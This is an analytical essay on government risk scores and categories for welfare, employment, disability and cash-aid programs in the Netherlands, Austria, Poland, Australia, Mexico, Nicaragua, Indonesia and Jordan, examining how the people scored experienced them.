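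The model picked Pepita Ceelie, who is 61 and chronically ill, for investigation. In 2021 investigators asked her to explain €150 that her brother had sent for her sixtieth birthday. They took more than five months to close the case and found nothing wrong. Reporters later let her type her details into a working copy of the model. Her score started at 0.35, the figure for an imaginary average person, and ended at 0.64. It jumped when she changed "male" to "female". "They don't know me, I'm not a number," she said.

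This is a fairly pure example of judgment by treatment. Ceelie felt that the city had processed her without looking at her, and she asked officials to call and talk to her instead. But her anger can't all be about the model, because the city had also investigated her in 2015, two years before it had the model.

In October 2021 another recipient, Imane, went to an interview a few weeks after abdominal surgery. She remembers feeling ashamed as an investigator's accusations carried through the thin cubicle walls. The investigators said she had brought the wrong bank statements and suspended her benefits for two days until she sent the right ones. The model ranked her as high risk, but she describes being humiliated by a person. Other investigators searched a mother's laundry, counted her toothbrushes and asked her intimate questions in front of her children. An official review later upheld the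 mother's complaint.

The consequences could be serious even without a finding of fraud. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, Rotterdam investigated thousands of people with high scores from 2018 onward, and hundreds lost their benefits altogether. Some of them may not have been entitled to the money, but the figures don't show how many had cheated.

Not all recipients object to being checked. Ceylan, a welfare recipient quoted in a doctoral thesis by Kersing (2026), accepts that some checking is necessary, though she thinks case managers tend to be "control freaks". She wants to see everything the municipality holds on her, including its notes.

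Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021 and went back to picking people at random. It has also relaxed its rules on gifts from family and friends, and the number of penalties it issued fell from 2,400 in 2019 to 749 in 2021. It then tried to design a better model but gave up because it could not rule out that facts such as language skills would stand in for a person's origin.

### The childcare benefits scandal

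The Dutch state pays part of working parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for families on low incomes. It pays in advance and works out the correct amount later, so parents may have to repay some of the money. Between 2005, when the scheme began, and 2019, the tax authority demanded huge repayments from many families and treated them as fraudsters, often over small errors. The government resigned over this in January 2021.

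From April 2013 to November 2019 the authority also used a risk model. Each month, before the authority paid out childcare and rent benefits, the model scored new and changed claims, and staff checked those with the highest scores. The junior finance minister told parliament that the model was designed to identify claims likely to contain mistakes (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021). It was trained on examples of correct and incorrect claims, and it used facts in combination. For example, two people registered at an address could be a parent and a child or two adults with no child, so the model used the number of residents together with the number of children.

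Officials describe this as a search for errors, not fraud. But when developers built the model in 2013, they trained it partly on cases from a register of fraud warnings and partly on checks of people whom staff had put on a watchlist. If staff applied the rules too strictly, the model would have learned to treat the results as examples of bad claims.

Not having Dutch nationality could raise a person's score. This could never trigger a check by itself, but it made one more likely. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that using nationality this way was unlawful and discriminatory. A letter from the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022) reports that staff checked about 79,000 people after the model picked them, and that single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were overrepresented. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls the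 use of nationality racial profiling, based on an assumption that some nationalities are more likely to cheat. Parents who learned about the criterion afterward had good grounds to agree, but they couldn't have known about it at the time because the tax authority kept the workings of the model secret.

### How a mistake became "intent"

The worst damage happened after selection. If a caseworker found a missing signature, or a small unpaid part of a parent's own share of the costs, the authority could reclaim the entire benefit. Parents who couldn't pay at once could ask for a personal payment plan, unless officials had marked them as responsible for "intent or gross negligence".

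This label often depended on the size of a parent's debt, although it sounds like a finding about the parent's character. Amnesty International reports that once officials had classed a parent as a fraudster, they added the label automatically if the parent owed more than €3,000, without checking the parent's intent. The junior minister admitted in a 2021 letter that officials often applied the label without enough evidence, or too quickly when the debt exceeded a certain amount.

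Suppose officials suspect two mothers of fraud because each forgot the same signature. Each has an €8,000 childcare bill and has to repay her whole benefit. The benefit covered 96% of the poorer mother's bill, so she owes €7,680 and also gets the label under the €3,000 rule. It covered a third of the richer mother's bill, so she owes about €2,660 and the rule doesn't apply to her. Only the poorer mother is officially to blame for the mistake they both made, and she also has the greater need for a payment plan.

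The benefits agency has since compared how it treated people picked by the model with how it treated others. In *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), it reports that the model had picked nearly 93,000 claims, about 26,000 of them for childcare. Staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of cases. About 12% of the childcare claims (3,085) led to the label for intent or gross negligence, compared with under 1% of the claims for rent benefit, where the sums are usually smaller.

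Agency staff then went through 2,400 files, half from the model and half from other kinds of checks, and two outside professors reviewed the design and results. The study found no sign that people picked by the model were treated more harshly. Staff had phoned these people, or an organization such as their childcare center, somewhat more often than in the other group. Staff had also flagged them more often for a manual check of every future change, although this rarely led to new demands for evidence.

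This is useful evidence that the score did not make caseworkers crueler. It doesn't show that being picked was harmless, because the same strict agency was also checking the people in the comparison group. Someone the model didn't pick might have avoided a check entirely. The agency also acknowledges that the comparison group for rent benefit turned out to be unsuitable.

In the childcare sample, staff wrote to 448 people the model had picked to ask for information, and 221 gave no reply or an incomplete one. Only 71 of those 221 got a reminder. In the comparison group, 14 out of 197 did. In some procedures, the agency stopped the benefit in the same letter that reminded people to respond, although the law required it to wait. A parent who had overlooked one letter, or sent two documents out of three, could lose the benefit without first getting a reminder.

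### What parents heard

Dulce Gonçalves Tavares, a single mother of three, testified under oath to a Dutch parliamentary inquiry that she had opened a demand for €125,000 and assumed it meant €125 (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een openbaar verhoor*, 2023). The letter said she had provided too little information, but not what was missing or how the authority had calculated the sum. When she phoned to ask, officials told her she had committed fraud. She asked them to prove it and got no answer.

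The authority took so much of her wages that she sometimes had about €250 a month left for the whole family, and her children did not always have breakfast. She wrote letters by hand, begging for enough money to feed them. At first she blamed herself, wondered how she could have been so stupid, and told almost nobody. Years later she read her file and found notes from staff who wrote that parents should get no mercy, and from others who believed she was telling the truth.

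Gonçalves Tavares felt judged, and the people judging her had said so. But the risk score probably did not start her case, because the large demand came in 2009, four years before the model existed. Officials eventually told her that they had linked her to a childcare center that was committing fraud. According to the 2021 letter to parliament, such investigations didn't use the model. The 2022 letter corrected this, because a screening team had added risk scores to its assessments. A score could therefore have played a part later in a case like hers, though nothing in her testimony shows that it did.

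Another parent, Chermaine Leysner, told Politico reporter Heikkilä that her first thought on getting the tax bill was "Don't worry, this is a big mistake." She didn't begin by feeling judged. The ordeal lasted nine years and contributed to depression, burnout and the end of her relationship. She worked constantly, and her son still sometimes went to school with a hole in his shoe. Most of the harm she describes comes from the debt, and would have been just as bad if the authority had picked her at random.

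The label itself harmed parents, because it kept them from dealing with a debt in the ordinary ways and implied that they deserved it. The inquiry's final report, the Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht*, concluded that officials had treated people who made a small mistake as "fraudsters". This finding covers the whole system of benefits and fraud policy, of which the model was only one part. The model's main effect on the parents it selected was to send them into a process that punished mistakes as if they were crimes.

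### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with Smart Check, a model that used only 15 facts about each applicant to pick out new welfare applications for closer investigation. In its Algorithm Register entry, the city said its tests showed that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, such as age and nationality. It also said the model was better than city staff at spotting which applications needed investigating.

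Smart Check also had the advantage of screening people when they applied, so a check could delay or prevent a payment but could not by itself lead to a demand to repay years of benefits. Applicants would still have been under suspicion, but without the kind of debt that ruined families in the childcare scandal.

The city also consulted the Participatieraad, a citizen council on work and income. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) credits the council with valuable input on the design and use of the model. A project overview on Openresearch.amsterdam says that the developers found it hard to present the project in a way people could understand. If the developers struggle to explain the model, welfare recipients can hardly judge whether it is insulting. Nor does giving advice on a model amount to agreeing to be scored by it.

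The city then tried Smart Check on real applications. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025), an investigation for MIT Technology Review, reports that the model was still neither fair nor effective enough in the pilot, despite the time and money the city had spent on following best practice. Two council parties, GroenLinks and D66, asked for an extra session on how the model worked and what the evaluation had found. On April 17, 2024, the council agreed with the alderman in charge that the city should stop.

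Amsterdam deserves some credit for testing its claims and acting on the result. Its experience also shows that good test results on old data are weak evidence of how a model will treat new applicants. Even if the model had passed every fairness test, the city would still have had to decide what to write to the people it flagged, most of whom might be honest.

### France's family benefits score

France's family benefits agency, CNAF, also uses a risk score. On October 15, 2024, Amnesty International and 14 partner organizations, led by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, asked the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, to stop the agency from using it. Amnesty pointed to the Dutch childcare scandal as a warning. The complaint shows what advocates object to, but French families may see the score differently or not know about it.

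### Britain's reviews of Universal Credit

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age, and the Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that picks claims for review. In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation in each year since 2023, how often the suspicion had proved correct, and how the results differed between groups protected by equality law. The government gave none of these figures. It replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that the department doesn't use AI or machine learning to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation".

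The word "directly" keeps the reply accurate even if a model picks a claim for review and a member of staff then finds something odd and passes it to a fraud team. Rotterdam could have said much the same about its own model, since an employee always made the decision.

The department describes its Targeted Case Reviews as checks on claims "at risk of being incorrect", which explains only why a claim is selected. But in the same reply it lists them among its measures to tackle fraud, alongside up to 3,000 extra counter-fraud staff. It also promises £14.6 billion in savings by 2030–31 from "fraud, error and debt activity", without saying how much would come from each. A claimant who has made an honest mistake and gets a review letter cannot tell from this whether the department is treating the case as fraud, error or debt.

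## Employability categories and disability support assessments

Employment offices also sort jobseekers, usually to decide who gets help finding work rather than whom to check for fraud. Austria and Poland divided unemployed people into three groups, and a person's group affected which courses and advice the office offered. Australia plans to score disabled people's support needs and use the scores to set their budgets.

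Very little of the evidence comes from people describing how they interpreted a category they had received. Most comes from agency documents, academics and disability organizations. The job-seekers who speak for themselves are 13 migrants in Berlin, and they were reacting to a questionnaire that no office had used on them.

### How Austria formed its three groups

In October 2018, Austria's public employment service, the AMS, announced a model that predicted each person's chance of finding unsubsidized work, and it began testing the model soon afterward. *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) explains how the model made these predictions. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) describes what the AMS meant to do with them.

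| Group | Who belongs to it | Planned help |
|---|---|---|
| High chances | Over 66% chance of at least 90 days' work in the next 7 months | Less training, since they will probably find a job anyway |
| Middle chances | Everyone else | Most of the training money |
| Low chances | Under 25% chance of at least 180 days' work in the next 2 years | Less training, and advice from an outside organization |

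The model added up a weight for each fact about a person and converted the total, *t*, into a probability using the formula 1 / (1 + e^−t). The full system had 96 versions, for people with different work records and lengths of unemployment. Holl and colleagues published one sample equation, for the seven-month prediction made on the day someone registers as unemployed.

That equation starts at 0.10, for an Austrian man under 30 who left school at the minimum age and has worked steadily in services. Being a woman subtracts 0.14. Being 30 to 49 subtracts 0.13, and being 50 or older subtracts 0.70. Caring for children or relatives subtracts 0.15, but only for women. The AMS said this was because it had seen a minimal effect on men's prospects.

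Suppose Lukas and Anna are both under 30, come from another EU country, finished an apprenticeship and worked in a factory. They differ only in sex.

| | Lukas | Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Citizen of another EU country | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Apprenticeship | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Production job | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Woman | 0 | −0.14 |
| **Total** | **0.71** | **0.57** |
| **Chance of 90 days' work** | **67.0%** | **63.9%** |
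| **Group** | **High** | **Middle** |

The minus sign next to "female" gets Anna better access to training than Lukas in this case, although it caused a public row and people might understandably read it as a statement about what women are worth. Holl and colleagues report that among people with complete records, 39% of men and 21% of women started in the high group, and 3% of men and 5% of women in the low group. That leaves 58% of men and 74% of women in the middle group, which was to get most of the money. The weight would hurt a woman near the lower cut-off, where losing a few points could keep her off a course.

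Another weight is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model's scores were judgments of people's character. A moral ranking would presumably give a lower score to someone who was repeatedly out of work. The equation instead adds 1.98 for a person who registered as unemployed in at least three of the past four years, which raises the baseline Austrian man's chances from 52% to 89%. Many of these people are probably seasonal workers who expect to return to a job.

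### Why the middle group came first

The AMS justified its plan by expected benefit. According to Allhutter and colleagues, in the agency's experience expensive programs did little to improve the hiring chances of people in the high and low groups.

But the AMS grouped people by their chance of finding work, not by how much a course would change it. A course might raise one person's chance from 20% to 35% and another's from 50% to 55%. The AMS used the chance of work as a proxy for benefit, and it seems to have been a poor one. *Algorithmic Profiling*, an evaluation from the Austrian research institute WIFO, found no systematic evidence that programs worked less well for people with low prospects than for those with medium ones. Moving money from the low group to the middle group would not have produced the efficiency the AMS expected.

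People in the low group could accept that their chances of finding work were poor and still ask why that should mean less training.

The prediction was fairly accurate. Among people with complete records, about 85% of those who started in the low group missed the two-year target. Only 4% started in that group, but 45% of those still unemployed after a year were in it. A client could therefore drop a category after a year of applying for jobs, and might well take this as a comment on how hard they had tried.

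### What advisers were to tell clients

AMS's *Arbeitsmarktchancen*, a script from December 2019, told advisers how to answer clients' questions. Advisers were to be honest and respectful, avoid abbreviations, and talk about the client's opportunities rather than percentages. If a client asked why their chances looked so poor, the adviser was to say that this was "not my personal assessment" but the result of a probability calculation. The adviser could then name the two facts that had affected the result most.

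This part of the script is a sensible attempt to keep a forecast from sounding like an insult, but the lines that soon follow undermine it. Advisers were also supposed to say that their own judgment always counted for more than the computer's result, and that they could change the category. If an adviser then leaves a client in the low group, the client can reasonably conclude that the adviser agrees with the result.

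The low group would not lose any unemployment benefit, and advisers would still send them job openings. They had to attend an information day at an outside counseling service, which offered workshops, help with applications, and training and health programs. Everything after that day was voluntary. People who accepted the service would see their AMS adviser less often, and those who declined would have at least one appointment every four months. According to the same script, passing the low group to outside organizations would free up advisers' time for people with middling chances.

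If a client complained that the system discriminated against women, older people and disabled people, the adviser was to reply that the labor market discriminated and the model only showed it. AMS officials also spoke of the market's "harsh reality". This argument is a fair defense of the forecast, but a weaker defense of giving people less training because employers are prejudiced against them.

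The agency made a better argument when it said that human advisers had estimated clients' chances more pessimistically than the software had. It also said that it had set the cut-offs so that mistakes would mostly put people in the middle group, where they would get more help. In a set of training slides (AMS, 2020), it described the score as a "second opinion" for advisers, who would make the decision in most cases.

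### The Austrian court case

The legal dispute was about how much the score would influence advisers. Austria's data protection authority stopped the project in August 2020, a few months before the planned national launch, because it found no proper legal basis and considered the system prohibited automated profiling. The AMS went to court, and Eurofound (2025) reports that one court overturned an earlier judgment and sent the case back. On September 1, 2025, according to the same report, the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the AMS.

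The court found that advisers always interviewed people first and had the training and authority to correct the model, according to PPC Land, a trade news site. Rotterdam defended its fraud model on similar grounds.

By the time the court sided with the AMS, the agency had already had to delete the system, losing almost all of a €2.5 million investment. Its head, Johannes Kopf, said the agency would not revive it. In VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, Kopf complains that critics had prejudged the project and damaged trust in institutions. He also says anyone building such a tool today would probably use AI instead of regression.

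### Poland's three profiles

Poland had a similar system from 2014 to 2019. Profile I was for people close to getting a job and profile III for people furthest from one. Those in profile II could get the widest range of help, much as in Austria's plan.

Polish counselors could also overrule the computer, but they accepted its profile in 99.4% of cases, according to *Algorithmic Tools in Public Employment Services* (Scott, Wang and colleagues, 2022). Experts at a workshop held by Scott and colleagues said the system logged every change and some counselors were afraid their managers were using the system to watch them, though counselors might simply have agreed with the profiles. The Austrian court considered advisers' training and formal powers in a system that had never run nationally, so it couldn't know how often they would have used those powers.

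Polish job-seekers couldn't appeal against their profile, and anyone who refused profiling lost their official status as unemployed, along with access to public healthcare. The officials behind the system thought it would work less well if job-seekers understood it. Allhutter and colleagues cite research in which counselors became more suspicious of people who asked how the computer had reached its result. A job-seeker who sensed that suspicion would have good reason to conclude from their treatment that they were being judged, whatever their profile.

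Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that parliament, not a minister, had to decide what data employment offices could use to profile unemployed people. The profiling system ended the next year.

### What job-seekers in Berlin said

In October 2021, Scott and colleagues met with 13 unemployed migrants in Berlin, most of them refugees. They discussed the employment office and reviewed a translated version of the Work Profiler, a Dutch questionnaire that predicts whether someone will find a job within a year.

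One participant thought that a low result "would demotivate me", because trying would seem pointless. Another said that a positive result would be energizing and that "with a negative evaluation, I can learn from my mistakes". The second participant treated a forecast as feedback on their conduct. Being over 50 or living in a region with few jobs isn't a mistake, but in the Austrian model those two facts could lower someone's score more than most other facts about them.

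Another participant cared more about the conversation than the result. This person said that praise or criticism didn't matter, but "how you talk to me" did, and that it should always be with respect. This fits the group-value model. Some participants felt that human counselors had already treated them badly. One had to stand outside the door during an appointment, and another was offered supermarket work despite having a university degree.

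Most of the group didn't object to profiling itself. They expected something like the skills tests they had taken before, and thought it could help them find their way in an unfamiliar job market. But they objected to using it to withhold help or put pressure on people, and one said that "there is enough pressure" already. Some also thought a computer would miss things, such as the personality that makes an employer want to hire someone.

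None of the remarks that Scott and colleagues quote describes a low score as a statement about a person's worth, but none of the participants had just received one. They also spoke fairly good German and were on an 18-month course funded by the employment office, so they had done better out of the system than many migrants. People who had arrived recently, or whom the office had turned down, might have been less relaxed about a low score.

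### What the name of a category adds

In Austria the three groups were also called A, B and C. People will probably read C as the worst grade, as it would be at school, but the letters indicated how soon people were likely to find work, and group B was to get the most help.

In one document, the ministry planned to "stabilize their personal situation and strengthen their motivation" for people in group C. Allhutter and colleagues object that this makes them sound unstable and unmotivated. The formula had no data on either trait, and the AMS admitted that it couldn't measure soft skills. Someone in group C who heard that they needed motivating would be right to feel judged by the people describing the group, rather than by the formula.

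Even "low chances" suggests that the problem lies with the person. In the sample equation, living in one of the weakest job markets subtracts 0.83, more than being over 50 or having a health problem does. If Lukas moved to such a place, his chance of work would fall from 67% to 47%, though he would be the same worker.

The title of *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, a study of how employment services explain their decisions, uses another common way of describing job-seekers. Although the wording sounds neutral, it usually implies that the job-seeker should close the distance, even though a new factory in the area would shorten it just as well.

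Scott and colleagues didn't test different names with their participants, so we can only guess how much the wording matters. The same doubt applies to "Problem Solving Status," the status San Francisco gives people who score too low for housing.

### Australia's plan to turn support needs into budgets

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. The government plans to base participants' budgets on a standard assessment, the Instrument for the Classification and Assessment of Support Needs (I-CAN). An assessor interviews the person about areas of life such as getting around, communicating and looking after themselves, and rates how often they need support and how much.

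A budget model would then combine the scores for these areas, giving some more weight than others. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) reported that people had asked to see the scores and weightings, and promised more detail later in the year, after further testing.

Suppose Grace has a condition that comes and goes, and the assessor rates her need for help with washing and dressing at 2. If each point adds $5,000 a year, she gets $10,000 for that need. If the interview had fallen in a bad month and she had scored 4, she would have got $20,000. The real model may well be more complicated, but Grace would still have a reason to describe her worst days, as homeless people do when they want to qualify for housing.

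The name "I-CAN" is cheerful, and a little misleading. People will get more money for what they can't do without help.

The government's case is partly about consistency. Two people with the same needs should get the same budget, regardless of who interviews them or how many specialists' reports they could afford. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's consultation page *NDIS rules* (2026) says the department wants the scheme to be fairer, more transparent, sustainable and person-centered, where "sustainable" refers to money. The department's *NDIS Reforms Consultation Hub* (2026) says the scheme is growing far faster than any comparable program and attributes part of the cost to "plan inflation". A participant whose budget shrinks may suspect that saving money was the main purpose.

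In June 2026, a Senate committee recommended that the government's NDIS bill go ahead with only minor changes. The DSA Consortium (2026), a disability group, called the recommendation extremely disappointing. Parliament passed the bill on August 19. According to NDIS (2026), the law changes who can join the scheme, how it manages plans and how participants can use their funding. The detailed rules for assessments and budgets are separate, and the government held another consultation on them from August to October. It has delayed the new planning system until April 1, 2027.

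### Is the tool wrong, or is the classification?

Many of the Australian objections are about whether I-CAN works, though the government calls it the gold standard. Amaze (2026), an autism organization, told the department in March that nobody had tested the tool's validity, accessibility or cultural safety with autistic people. In its *RVA Submission NDIS New Framework Planning Rules* (2026), Rare Voices Australia found no published evidence that the version customized for the NDIS was reliable or fair, and worried about people like Grace whose conditions fluctuate. In September, Weisenberger's *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?* (2026) reported on a Senate submission from an independent researcher who questioned the tool's scientific basis.

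These disputes also show a limit to the argument for consistency, because a tool could consistently underestimate autistic people's needs. Good trials could settle much of the disagreement by checking whether two assessors give the same person the same score, and whether the resulting budget covers the support that person turns out to need.

The Justice and Equity Centre's *Submission on new framework planning NDIS Rules* (2026) objects that the agency running the scheme records people's medical diagnoses and uses them to decide funding, but sends participants a "Notice of Impairment" that lists only broad categories. Trials wouldn't answer this objection, because participants can't challenge a classification they haven't seen, whether or not it is correct. The notice's title can't help much either, since it describes people by what is wrong with them rather than by the support they will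 get.

Other respondents asked the department not to let unpaid help from relatives replace funded support. This complaint is about policy, so a more accurate assessment or a kinder label would not resolve it.

All these objections come from organizations, one researcher and the department's summary of what people told it. They help identify the tool's weaknesses but don't show whether participants will take a low score personally. Participants' submissions to the Senate would be better evidence of what they fear, but they can't show how participants will react because the new planning system hasn't started.

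## Poverty scores for cash aid

Governments that want to give cash to their poorest families often have no record of what those families earn, because most of them work informally. Many governments therefore estimate how poor each family is from things a visitor can see, such as the roof, and rank families by the estimate.

Poverty scores for cash aid are a good test of whether people take a low ranking as a moral judgment. Most of the evidence comes from people ranked by a formula, on both sides of the cut-off. In rural Mexico and Nicaragua, many people who got nothing attributed this to luck, God or a missed visit. In Jordan, some applicants were angrier and felt that the questions ignored how hard their lives were.

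### How a proxy means test works

A proxy means test predicts how well off a family is from facts that are harder to hide than income, which an ordinary means test checks. Statisticians start with a survey that recorded what families spend, along with facts about their homes and members. They use it to give each fact a weight, an estimate of how much that fact raises or lowers a family's likely spending. Officials then collect only those facts from everyone else and add up the weights for each family.

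Suppose Sari and Dewi are neighbors, and each household spends 300,000 rupiah per person per month. The government gives cash to any household with predicted spending below 320,000. The weights here are invented and are in thousands of rupiah.

| | Sari | Dewi |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 380 | 380 |
| Three children | −75 | −75 |
| Tiled roof | 0 | +20 |
| **Predicted spending** | **305** | **325** |
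| Actual spending | 300 | 300 |

Sari gets the cash aid and Dewi doesn't. The formula includes Dewi's roof, which her husband paid for before he hurt his back, but not his injury. Dewi would have qualified if she had a fourth child.

Real formulas use more facts but produce the same kind of error. *Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) studied an Indonesian test with 49 indicators, including wall type, televisions, motorbikes and the education of the head of the household. On average, the formulas explained 48% of the variation in household spending, so they were bound to misclassify many families.

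Nothing in Dewi's score concerns her conduct, and she would be unlikely to take 20 points for a roof as an insult. But families in her position rarely see the points, so they have to find their own explanation for why the neighbors got money.

### Luck and missed visits in Mexico

Mexico's Progresa program gave cash to families in extreme poverty if their children attended school and the family went to a clinic regularly. The payments were worth about a fifth of a poor household's income. The government picked poor localities, then used a household census and a formula to pick families within them.

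*The Impact of PROGRESA on Community Social Relationships* (Adato 2000) reports on 23 focus groups that researchers held in the summer of 1999 with 230 people from six states. Eighty participants received cash aid, 80 didn't, and the rest were *promotoras*, recipients whom the others had elected to deal with program staff.

About 90% of the comments on the selection called it unfair, mostly because it had missed people in need. Participants blamed the census. They said the interviewer had come when a family was out and never returned, or had asked questions in a language the family didn't understand well. Some people had refused to answer because they had heard rumors about what the government would do with the information. Others had overstated what they had because they were ashamed of how poor they were. Like homeless people who hide things from an interviewer, these families could end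 up with a lower priority because they feared the interviewer's judgment.

Other participants talked about luck. One woman who didn't receive the benefit said "it is our luck, or because we weren't home" and added that she wasn't upset. Another said that the beneficiaries were luckier. A group of beneficiaries described the selection as a draw.

The program chose recipients by a formula, not a lottery, but left people to guess how it worked. Adato and Roopnaraine explain in *Conditional Cash Transfer Programs, Participation, and Power* that the formula was complicated, and that officials had cause to worry that people who knew the criteria would understate what they owned. Many villagers didn't know that selection had anything to do with poverty. According to Adato, some promotoras told people that selection was luck, so not all villagers came up with that explanation themselves.

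The official explanation might not have convinced them anyway. Participants repeatedly said that everyone in the village was poor. When a facilitator in Guerrero kept asking how to tell who was poor and who wasn't, a woman replied, "we are telling you that everyone here is poor". If two families don't really differ, luck is a sensible explanation for why only one of them gets money.

The belief that families were chosen by a draw was also fairly comfortable. A family that thought it had lost a draw didn't need to feel ashamed or blame the neighbors, and could hope to win next time. But it had no reason to ask anyone to correct a mistake in its census form. Progresa had planned for each community to check the list, but the village assemblies mostly just enrolled the people already on it.

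Others took it less calmly. A doctor and a clinic clerk in Puebla said that people without the benefit felt "sort of rejected", as if nobody took them into account. A promotora in Querétaro reported that people without it refused to do community work because the government didn't "recognize" them. These are fairly clear cases of judgment by treatment, though both accounts of the feeling are secondhand.

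One woman in Michoacán who didn't get the money cared more about how her neighbors treated her than about the government. She said they spoke to her kindly, but that she would feel bad if they acted superior because they had gone to collect a payment. The ranking might have humiliated her if her neighbors had treated it as a mark of status.

### What the selection did to neighbors

About 100 comments in the Mexican focus groups described relations between beneficiaries and non-beneficiaries as fine, usually because people knew that the beneficiaries hadn't chosen themselves. About 90 described envy, gossip or worse, often in the same villages. Adato counted comments, not people, so these figures don't measure how many people felt either way.

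The trouble tended to arise on payment days. A beneficiary in Michoacán said that others called them "lazy old women" as they went to collect their checks. This is an unexpected case of the deservingness heuristic, because the people accused of laziness were the ones who had ranked high enough to get help.

Villagers had long cleaned streets and schools together, but in some places people without the benefit stopped coming because they felt the others were getting paid. A promotora in Querétaro said that people had knocked over stone fences the beneficiaries had just rebuilt. Of the 17 doctors interviewed, 13 had seen problems between the two groups, though about a quarter of those 13 thought the problems weren't serious. In a household survey, only 2% of beneficiaries reported more trouble with neighbors, perhaps because they took "trouble" to mean open fights or were wary of criticizing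 the program to an interviewer.

Promotoras in Guerrero found that people calmed down once someone had submitted a petition for them. Some beneficiaries wanted to pool part of their money for people who received none, although few seem to have done it.

The program later surveyed communities again and added 1.7 million families, mostly between 2002 and 2004. It also introduced a much better appeals system. Adato and Roopnaraine think people probably came to understand the selection better too, so the talk of luck may date mainly from the early years.

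### Being chosen in Nicaragua

Adato and Roopnaraine also studied a similar program in Nicaragua, where researchers interviewed 125 households in six communities. Many people there thought that the government had drawn a map and that unlucky families lived "outside the line", which they hoped would move. Their explanation was mostly accurate, since officials had used census boundaries that didn't match the villages.

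One beneficiary told neighbors who had missed out that, according to the Bible, "many are called but few are chosen". She was trying to explain something she didn't understand, and added that the organization that did the survey had made the decision. Fate is not always a kinder explanation than a formula, because someone who could shrug off a government lottery may wonder why God didn't choose them.

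Some Nicaraguans read the selection as a ranking of people. A beneficiary said those who didn't get the money could get upset because "they think that we were considered more important than them". In some communities, people said missing out had damaged self-esteem. Parents spoke most openly about their children. One mother described another boy showing her son everything in the new backpack that the program had helped pay for. In two of the six communities, families who received the benefit took up a collection so that the other children could have school supplies too.

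The evidence from the two countries shows that many people explained their poverty score as something other than a judgment of them, and that being left out hurt more when their neighbors' new shoes and bags kept reminding them of it. It doesn't rule out that some people felt judged by the score.

### Asking the neighbors to rank each other in Indonesia

If people dislike being judged, they might prefer a formula to having their neighbors decide who is poor. Alatas and colleagues tested a similar idea with the Indonesian government. Protests over an earlier cash program had become so bad that more than 2,000 village officials refused to take part in that program.

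The experiment covered 640 neighborhoods, with an average of 54 households each. Every household on the final list received about $3 once, a little more than a day's wage. The researchers randomly assigned each neighborhood to one of three methods:

- **Formula:** officials visited every home, and a computer ranked the households by predicted spending.
- **Community ranking:** residents met and ranked every household from richest to poorest.
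- **Mixture:** residents ranked everyone, and officials then applied the formula to the households at the bottom.

At the meetings, a facilitator hung a string across the room, held up cards with the names of two households and asked which was better off. The facilitator then placed the remaining cards one at a time. This took an hour and 40 minutes on average, and the rankings seem to have become less accurate as people got tired.

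The researchers had already surveyed a sample of households about their spending, so they could check the results against a poverty line of about $2 a day, adjusted for local prices.

| | Formula | Community | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households wrongly included or left out | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Neighborhood heads who called the method appropriate | 57% | 94% | 76% |
| Complaints in the comment box, per neighborhood | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
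| Complaints to the neighborhood head | 4.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 |

The formula was slightly more accurate, mainly because it misclassified fewer families near the line. It still missed 52% of poor households. Simulations suggested that the choice of method would not significantly change the country's poverty rate.

People were much happier with the community's list. A survey of ordinary households in Central Java found the same preference, and respondents wanted fewer changes to that list. Combining the community's ranking with the formula did no better than the formula alone in that survey, although it drew fewer complaints. Perhaps residents resented spending an evening on a ranking that officials could then overrule.

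Satisfaction was about the same in neighborhoods where only a few local leaders attended, so taking part wasn't what won people over. The leaders didn't favor themselves, either. Whatever their income, they and their relatives were about 7 percentage points less likely to get the money under community ranking than under the formula.

The better explanation is that residents meant something different by "poor". They treated widows, for example, as poorer than their spending suggested, and gave more weight to a family's ability to earn. Someone at a meeting could have mentioned Dewi's husband's bad back. Residents' rankings also agreed more closely with people's own views of how poor they were.

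This counts against the idea that people object to poverty scores because they feel judged. Deciding in public which neighbors are better off is about as personal as a ranking can get, yet it caused fewer complaints than the computer's scores did. But the satisfaction questions were about the method and the list, so they don't show whether anyone felt humiliated. The stakes were also low, and neighbors might object more to a ranking that decided a fifth of their income.

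### "Not among the poorest" in Jordan

Jordan's Takaful program, which began in 2019 with World Bank support, automated much more of the process. Families applied, usually online, and the National Aid Fund combined their answers with records from 37 government agencies. It first removed families who didn't meet the basic rules. Then an algorithm with 57 indicators ranked the rest, and the poorest got between 40 and 136 dinars a month ($56 to $192). In the first half of 2022, more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places.

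Families who didn't get the aid received a message saying they were "not among the poorest". This described their rank, and it may have been correct for some families. But a family that couldn't pay its rent could easily read it as a denial that they were poor at all.

Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) draws on 70 interviews, 45 of them with people who had applied for Takaful or for unspecified support. Abdelhameed, a father of two, earned 250 dinars a month in a coffee shop. He spent 140 on rent and 320 on everything else, and relatives abroad sometimes helped. He could submit the form only after lowering the expenses he reported to match his income. "The questions asked don't reflect the reality we exist in," he said.

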